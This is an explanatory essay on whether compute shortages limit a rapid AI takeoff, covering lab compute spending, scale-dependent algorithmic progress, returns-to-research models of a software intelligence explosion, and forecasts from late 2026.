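# Compute limits on AI takeoff, and the forecast that AI will mainly drive digitalization and financialization

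## The two forecasts and the terms they use

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years and ends in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. People who expect one argue that AI research is itself intellectual work, so once AI systems can do most of it, they will build better systems, which will do the research better still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organization RAND, describes how this loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before it affects the wider economy. The AI developer Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. In *Anthropic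 Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Two other forecasts conflict with this one. The compute forecast is that takeoff will take more than a few years. AI research needs compute, which is computing power, measured as a quantity of calculations or as the chips that perform them. Chips and data centers are expensive and slow to build, so on this view AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for hardware, however clever they become. The digitalization forecast is that AI will mainly spread cheap information processing, so that more work becomes digital and people price, trade and finance more of economic life.

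The two forecasts are compatible, but a person can hold one without the other. For example, someone can think that a shortage of chips rules out a rapid takeoff and still expect AI to remake medicine over twenty years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the doubters as united mostly by disbelief and "a more eclectic group" than the people who expect AI to transform society. Sarma and colleagues separate two kinds of doubt that are often confused, which they call the "persistent bottleneck" position and "economic skepticism." People who hold the first think a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligent AI. Economic skeptics may grant fast technical progress and still expect the economy to transform only in the 2040s or later.

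### Takeoff from Good to Christiano

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In this passage, Good mentions no input to machine design except intelligence.

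In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff on a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes that debate and its sequel. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that more compute and the new AIs' own contributions would take AI from human-like to superintelligent in a few hours to a few years.

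Yudkowsky later pressed the point against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer hardware to keep improving at its historical pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked whether minds running a million times as fast as a human's would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. By simple proportion, they would need less than a minute. Astral Codex Ten's retelling adds that inputs other than thinking speed would realistically dominate at that point, a caveat that the compute forecast largely elaborates.

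In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff and proposed a test to settle the dispute. He defined a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because whoever can build a powerful thing could have built a slightly worse version earlier, and slightly worse versions are usually still useful. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

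Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years, would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. It would require growth of about 19 percent a year, while output now grows roughly 3 percent a year and doubles about every 25 years. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Yudkowsky rejected both Christiano's forecast and his use of economic output to measure takeoff. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, so output might barely grow while AI abilities advance quickly in the laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Much of the disagreement over fast and slow takeoff has been about what to measure. A three-year takeoff, for example, would be moderate by Bostrom's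 definition and could be slow by Christiano's, provided that a four-year doubling of output had come first. It would clearly be rapid in the sense used in the compute forecast, which predicts no rapid takeoff.

### What a lab does with its chips

Good's machine needed only intelligence, but real AI research also needs chips, which developers use in three ways. Training compute is used to create a model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, before or alongside the final training run. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, whether it is answering a customer or doing research for the lab that made it.

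OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best documented case. The research group Epoch AI reconstructed its 2024 spending from press reports of documents that investors had received. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on research and development, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. About a quarter of the total therefore went to inference, 7 percent to final training, and the remaining two thirds to experiments and related work, such as basic research and generating synthetic data (training material that models produce). These numbers are rough because the documents used projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread part of its research costs.

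Other developers also seem to spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at two much smaller Chinese developers that had just gone public. Final runs took about 23 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, against just under 10 percent at OpenAI. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a big training run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of actual calculations than of spending. The division of compute also changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had roughly four times as much computing power in 2025 as a year before, and split it about evenly between inference and research and development.

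Forecasters of a rapid takeoff also expect experiments to keep needing a lot of compute. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, the leading company of 2027 gives 35 percent of its compute to research experiments, 20 percent to synthetic data, and only 5 to 10 percent to running the AIs that do the research. Running those AIs is inference, which uses the same stock of chips as their experiments, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

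In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, propose that AI companies move compute away from capabilities research and toward uses such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cut would be severe, since such research takes 64 percent of compute in their example lab. The estimate suggests that even people who expect the fastest takeoff think compute matters a good deal, though they don't think losing most of the compute used for this research would prevent a takeoff.

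### Complements and substitutes

The disagreement is over whether thinking can substitute for experiments or is a complement to them. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, so the scarce one limits output. In a pizzeria with one oven, a second cook helps, but a tenth has nothing to do because the oven is already full. Inputs are substitutes when plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If the pizzeria's delivery scooter breaks down, the owner can send two people on bicycles instead.

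Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. Idle cooks might find a way to fit more pizzas in the oven, or notice that half the pizzas are coming back uneaten and stop baking that kind. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

The compute forecast is a bet that the elasticity of substitution between researchers (human or AI) and experimental compute is well below 1, so that a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. People who disagree bet that the elasticity is higher, or that research raises algorithmic efficiency fast enough to make up for the shortage. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability.

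### Capability in the lab and use in the world

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. Sarma and colleagues treat how quickly AI diffuses as a separate question from how quickly its capabilities improve, and all four combinations of fast and slow are possible.

If capability gains and diffusion are both fast, the world changes within a few years. Those who expect this argue that very capable systems would remove the obstacles to their own adoption, for instance by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace. Yudkowsky's example of the self-driving cars describes fast gains with slow diffusion, where a laboratory has superintelligence while regulators are still deciding about the cars. Some people worry most about this combination because outsiders would have little warning.

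Slow gains can also go with fast diffusion. Models only a little better than the last ones could change many jobs without a takeoff if they were adopted quickly and nearly everywhere. If both gains and diffusion are slow, AI would look more like electricity, which took decades to show up in productivity figures.

A chip shortage can slow both capability gains and diffusion. Too little experimental compute slows the gains, while too little inference compute limits how many people can use existing models. There are signs of an inference shortage. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The digitalization forecast is compatible with either fast or slow diffusion, but it requires capability gains to stay fairly slow, or at least to stay out of the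 wider economy. If a rapid takeoff reached the economy, the forecast would describe only the first few years.

### Digitalization and financialization

Digitalization means converting records, decisions and workflows into forms that computers can handle, and reorganizing work around them. The reorganization is the larger part. An insurer that scans its paper claims has only converted its records. It reorganizes the work if it then uses software to read each claim, pay the simple ones and pass the rest to a specialist, because this changes who does what and in what order.

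Financialization is growth in the share of economic activity that people price, trade, lend against or run through financial institutions. The term covers at least three developments, any of which can happen without the others.

Financialization can mean a larger finance industry, with more of a country's workers, income or profits in banks, funds and insurers. AI could make the industry larger or smaller, since it might let a bank do the same business with half the staff.

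Another is that more things become tradable. Many assets and promises never reach a market because the transaction costs (the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them) are too high. For example, to lend against a small workshop's unpaid invoices, a lender would have to check each customer by hand, and the fee would wipe out the profit. If software can do the checking for pennies, someone may well lend against the invoices. More things could become tradable even while the finance industry shrinks.

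Companies also fund the build-out of AI itself with debt and with bets on future profits. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. (Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.) Even $542 billion is about eight years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, though some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years. The chipmaker Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its products.

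Arrangements like these are financialization by any definition, but they are weak evidence for the digitalization forecast. Investors might fund data centers because they expect a rapid takeoff. The data center boom could also collapse while cheap software kept making invoices tradable.

### AI in December 2026

Both forecasts must now account for very capable AI systems. Models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many disciplines, Sarma and colleagues put OpenAI's o1 model at about 8 percent in early results and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 37 percent by the start of 2026. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding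 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish that share and how they divide their compute.

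## The argument that limited compute prevents a rapid takeoff

Different people have defended different parts of the compute forecast. At full strength, the argument has five premises:

1. AI research needs large experiments.
2. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, and some of the best ideas barely help small models, so researchers cannot do all their testing cheaply.
3. Better models have needed more training compute.
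4. Automated researchers run on chips too, so they use up compute that their own experiments need.
5. Chips, chip factories and power plants take years to build.

If all five hold, a lab that automates its research gets many more ideas but little extra capacity to test them. Its progress might jump at first, as the AIs choose better experiments and waste less compute. After that, progress would slow to roughly the rate at which new chips arrive.

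### What experiments cost

The best evidence that research needs large experiments is how much labs pay for them, especially the roughly 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending that did not go to final training runs. The leaked figures behind Epoch AI's estimate list training and research separately, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them, so Epoch AI combined the two into a $5 billion total and then estimated the cost of the final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the high end of all three ranges gives about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total, so the 90 percent figure could be off by a fair amount and most of the spending would still have gone to something other than final training runs.

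Denain and Wu point out that a frontier lab has many plausible ideas and must run experiments to find out which ones work at scale. Companies further behind can copy what worked, so they should need fewer experiments. The evidence for this is thin. MiniMax puts a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, but most of the difference comes from one family of video models, and Z.ai's share looks similar to OpenAI's.

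These figures show how labs spend money today, when good researchers are scarce and expensive. A lab with a million cheap AI researchers might think longer about each experiment and run fewer. How much compute that would save depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. Some of the 90 percent went to synthetic data, which is not an experiment in the usual sense.

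### Gains that grow with scale

If tests on small models were a reliable guide to large ones, AI researchers could do most of their work on a few chips. The main evidence against this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates the sources of that gain.

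The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. The complete model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Including other studies' estimates for untested factors, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, so most of the 22,000-fold gain was missing at small scale.

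Next they trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continues up to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 when they learned to train models on more data instead of just making them larger, and this gain also grows with scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings, and more than ten of those come from the two changes that depend on scale.

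For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ calculations, the decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, compared with about 32-fold from ordinary improvement in chips over ten years.

This matters for takeoff because better software is supposed to make up for a shortage of chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, software has improved so quickly largely because labs kept adding chips, and part of the apparently steady invention is one old idea that helps more each year as models grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this finding to a world with fixed compute, using the higher totals in the first version of the MIT paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. Had training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations, it would have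 doubled about every 13 months, with almost all of that slower progress coming from the transformer.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted published advances into those that help models of any size and those that help only large ones. Multi-query attention, for example, helps large models because it saves memory, which small models have to spare. The group then tested several advances on a 165-million-parameter model. Three that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 times, while the gains reported in the literature for advances that need scale are 10 to 50 times or more. But the group tested only one size of model, so the sorting depends mostly on their reading of the literature.

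Some ideas work well in small models but fail in larger ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helps when compute is low but hurts once there is enough of it. It also cites newer work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat this design as a fixed twofold gain, but the newer estimates are 7-fold and 20-fold and rise with scale. If those are right, their paper understates how much progress has depended on compute.

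The paper has weaknesses, though. The 352 figure is an extrapolation from models far smaller than any commercial one. Few researchers tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might shrink the gap, but the scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the two trends is changed by 25 percent in either direction. The experiments also cover innovations only up to 2023, so they leave out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and they do not compare datasets.

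The missing datasets may be the most serious gap. Epoch AI thinks most software progress might come from better data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement than design did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, work that machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. Patel takes this as a reason to expect that AIs doing research could do the same work.

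The finding also doesn't establish the premise, because a gain that grows with scale can still be visible in a small model. In the MIT experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute even at the modest level of performance, and a researcher with a handful of chips would have noticed that. Researchers can also train several small models and extend the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did with models of under 30 million parameters.

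Tom Davidson of Forethought has raised a similar objection to Josephson's work. Josephson replies that leading labs now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is fair, but a cluster like the one that trained GPT-4.5 could run several hundred such experiments at once. The premise probably holds in a narrower form: small tests miss some ideas and mislead on others, so a lab needs large experiments for some ideas but not all. It is hard for outsiders to know how often small tests mislead. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss why the data that would settle such questions sits inside AI companies.

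### Training, running and building

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, and better models have mostly used more of it. GPT-5 is an exception, since OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Training compute alone is therefore a poor measure of the compute needed to develop a better model.

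In AI 2027's scenario, running automated researchers takes so little of the leading lab's compute that it displaces few experiments. Their need for chips therefore adds less to the argument than it seems to. The researchers would mostly be limited by the compute available for their experiments. If a lab had a hundred times as many researchers and twice as much experimental compute, each researcher would have a fiftieth as much experimental compute as before.

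A lab can add compute without waiting the years it takes to build chip factories and power plants, because it can outbid other users for existing chips. According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers. A lab can also benefit from construction that others began years earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But a lab with a tenth of the world's chips could increase its compute at most tenfold by outbidding other users.

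### The predictions of 2023

Earlier skeptics made bolder claims. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at or below human cost, which they put at $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would all have to go right and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Their estimates included 60 percent for inventing the necessary algorithms, 16 percent for low enough running costs, 46 percent for a massive expansion of chip and power production, and 70 percent for avoiding derailment by war. The product of all ten was 0.4 percent. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low number, but thought their estimates fair.

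Nobody can score the headline forecast for another sixteen years. Their prediction that hardware would become at most about a hundred times as cost-efficient within fifteen years can be checked in about 2038. So far, software progress and spending on chips have gone against the pessimistic reading. Their insistence on a high bar, which separates AI that can do nearly everything from AI that is cheap but uneven, has held up better. Patel describes the uneven kind when he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but cannot be his video editor.

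The ten-step forecast is not really about takeoff, because one of its steps is cheap, capable robots, and a lab could build superintelligence without them.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post from about the same time, predicted that AI would "quite soon" run into limits of compute, algorithms and data, and would level off at around the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. The compute argument relied on the slowing of Moore's law, the historical trend of ever denser chips, but the slowdown has not stopped labs, which have since bought far more chips. The data argument assumed that developers had used up most of the good text, but filtering and synthetic text have since extended the supply. The author also argued that testing ideas in the real world takes time however intelligent the tester is, which still looks right.

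### Erdil and Besiroglu

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have made a more careful case. They worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, were among Ho's coauthors on the 22,000-fold estimate, and then founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Besiroglu put the date about five years earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave the same median of about 20 years and said most people would find it quite aggressive.

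In the interview, they argued from how quickly AI had gained new abilities. Over about a decade, it had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason about mathematics and code. That is roughly one big new ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. Besiroglu thought that several were still missing, perhaps including coherence over very long tasks and the ability to act independently. But he estimated that compute could grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. At one big ability per thousandfold increase, that would be enough for about one more.

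Patel objected that teaching a model to reason had taken only a little extra compute once developers had a good language model. Besiroglu answered that this looks easy only in hindsight, because a developer in 2015 would first have needed the chips, the trillions of words of training data and the faster models that reasoning builds on. Both points are reasonable, and counting big abilities doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on what one calls a big ability and on how many are left.

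Besiroglu also said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could play a newly released video game, one it had never seen, through to the end. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil, who has since joined Google DeepMind, now predicts roughly this by 2027, in the form of AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games store. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. He may not mean exactly what he meant when he said 2045, but his forecast seems to have moved about five years earlier in nineteen months.

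In the same debate, from November 2026, Erdil faced Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Patel, Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil himself said 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is more than 50 percent. Erdil attributed the gap to their different views on a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone makes AI progress accelerate in a self-sustaining way while compute stays fixed. He doubts there is enough evidence to expect this loop to run for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Both men agreed that the gap between their estimates is not huge, and that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

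### No takeoff, or a slower one

Some skeptics conclude from the compute argument that no takeoff is coming, while others conclude only that a takeoff will go no faster than the supply of chips allows. Erdil does not rule out a takeoff, since he gives a rapid one at least a 10% chance. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, comes closer to ruling one out. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong.

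The stronger conclusion holds only if good ideas can hardly ever make up for missing chips, and the evidence does not show this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used about 30.8 million, on better chips, for a Llama model of the same generation. Josephson, who gives these figures, adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, so the company still needed a lot of chips.

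The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, but it allows a faster takeoff than many skeptics seem to assume. OpenAI's spending tripled in 2026, and a lab that tripled its compute every year would have 27 times as much after three years. A takeoff that kept pace with that supply could still be rapid, finishing within a few years. Scarce compute is therefore a better argument against a takeoff in weeks or months than against one that takes a few years. To rule out the slower one, the growth in chip supply would also have to slow.

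A compute shortage that delays takeoff might even make it larger when it comes. Forethought points out that if each increase in compute makes new algorithms worth finding, a software intelligence explosion that began with training runs of 10³² calculations might use many ideas that are useless at 10²⁷.

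## The argument that software can take off without more compute

People who expect a software takeoff can accept most of the evidence about slow chip supply, because their argument doesn't depend on new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that hardware stops growing once AI can do all AI research, and ask whether better software alone could keep accelerating progress. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely than this case implies, because real labs would keep buying chips.

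### From research to more researchers

Software in this argument means everything but the chips: network designs, training methods, data, prompting, and the programs that let models use tools or work together.

The loop starts when AI does the research. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that they could probably run hundreds of thousands in early 2025, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies' research raises algorithmic efficiency, so chips that used to run one AI researcher can run two, or one better one. The larger or more capable team then works on the next improvement. Experiments also need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them, which begins to answer the argument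 that compute will limit takeoff.

The first AI systems to do research may need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. But each gain in efficiency reduces the thinking needed, so Eth and Davidson expect that soon after research is automated, AI will supply far more research labor than humans do. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that automation might shorten this to a month or two.

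After that initial jump, progress could speed up or slow down. In their simplest illustration, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress continues but keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

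### Returns to research

The variable *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson specifies that this effort is cognitive, so *r* measures the effect of additional thinking on software efficiency.

Let *A* be software efficiency and *R* all the research done so far. By the definition of *r*, *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*. With fixed chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to *A*, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The growth rate of *R* is therefore proportional to *A*/*R*, and the growth rate of *A* is *r* times that of *R*. Since *R* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−1/*r*).

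When *r* is above 1, that exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as software improves. When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is steady, and when *r* is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes 2^(1/*r*−1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take the following times.

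| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 2.7 years |

An *r* above 1 guarantees acceleration but not a rapid takeoff, because the speed depends just as much on how much automation shortens the first doubling. At an *r* of 1.2, the thousandfold gain still takes more than six years. All these times shrink in proportion to the time the first doubling takes, so if automation cut that to one month, the same gain would take about six months.

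A fizzle can also be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to a year of recent progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. It would also come when AI could already do all AI research.

Software keeps improving after a fizzle if the supply of chips keeps growing. When *r* is below 1 and the compute that runs the researchers grows steadily, the same equations settle at *r*/(1−*r*) software doublings for each doubling of compute, or about 2.3 when *r* is 0.7. The compute forecast would then be right that the chip supply determines the pace of progress, but software would double more than twice as often as compute.

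### What past research suggests about *r*

Humans still do much of the research, so forecasters can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson base one rough estimate on algorithms both inside and outside AI. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Comparing the two rates gives an *r* of around 4, a figure they say to treat with particular caution.

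They put more weight on image recognition, where Epoch AI had measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

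Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of *r*. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) multiply the gains from better basic training, which might double *r*. Efficiency figures also leave out entirely new abilities, and counting these might double it again. Their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips each year, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips.

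The final range includes both outcomes. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 30 percent less time. The upward adjustments make a large difference, because halving the image recognition estimate without them gives 0.7, and each doubling would then take longer than the last. The adjustments are reasonable guesses, since new abilities have plainly mattered more than achieving old ones with less compute, but nobody has measured them well.

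Halving *r* also looks about right given Forethought's notes on the MIT study. The notes imply that efficiency would have doubled only about half as often if training runs had stayed small. If research effort grew equally in both cases, *r* would also be about half as high with fixed compute. But almost all of that slower progress came from the transformer, so the comparison is a poor guide to a lab working with hundreds of thousands of modern chips.

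Even if *r* is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it has to fall eventually, because research cannot get unlimited ability out of a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the first automated researchers will already be close to this limit. Humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible. Labs will also probably train these AI researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain is thought to use by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient training is possible. But *r* could drop below 1 long before software reaches its limit if the remaining improvements are hard enough to find.

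Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that at the old rate of progress, hiring more people and adding compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. The human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to sustain the faster pace.

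Training time is another obstacle, since frontier models can take months to train. If each generation of AI researchers had to wait for a full training run, software could not double every few days. Eth and Davidson suggest that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A lab with a method 30 times as efficient could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Some improvements, such as better prompting, need no retraining. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems fair, but the delay makes the fastest doublings in the simple model unlikely in the first few months.

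### How large an explosion would be

An *r* above 1 doesn't determine how far the loop would go. In Forethought's follow-up paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that, once AI has fully automated the research, software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give only about a 20 percent chance to more than ten years of progress in under a year. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from both software and compute.

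To estimate roughly what this requires, suppose that software efficiency and training compute each double twice a year. Three years of progress is then about twelve doublings, all of which would have to come from software. In the simple model, twelve doublings fit into a year if each takes a month and *r* is 1. If the first takes two months, *r* has to be about 1.3. Both cases are within the ranges Eth and Davidson consider plausible, but neither is a safe assumption.

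Davidson and Houlden also model two factors that the simple version leaves out. The first is how far software is from its limits, which is hard to estimate because nobody has built anything close to them. The second is the diminishing return to parallel labor. Ten researchers usually accomplish less in one year than one researcher does in ten, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. A million copies of an AI researcher would therefore speed up research by much less than a millionfold.

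### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also put a 35 to 65 percent chance on AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

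Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

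They then projected the superhuman researcher's arrival in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgment about which ideas to pursue) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, while staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work give mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. The median moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

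The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on Anthropic's recent pace or on reports from its staff. If AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, most of the dates would shift together. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that estimate. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

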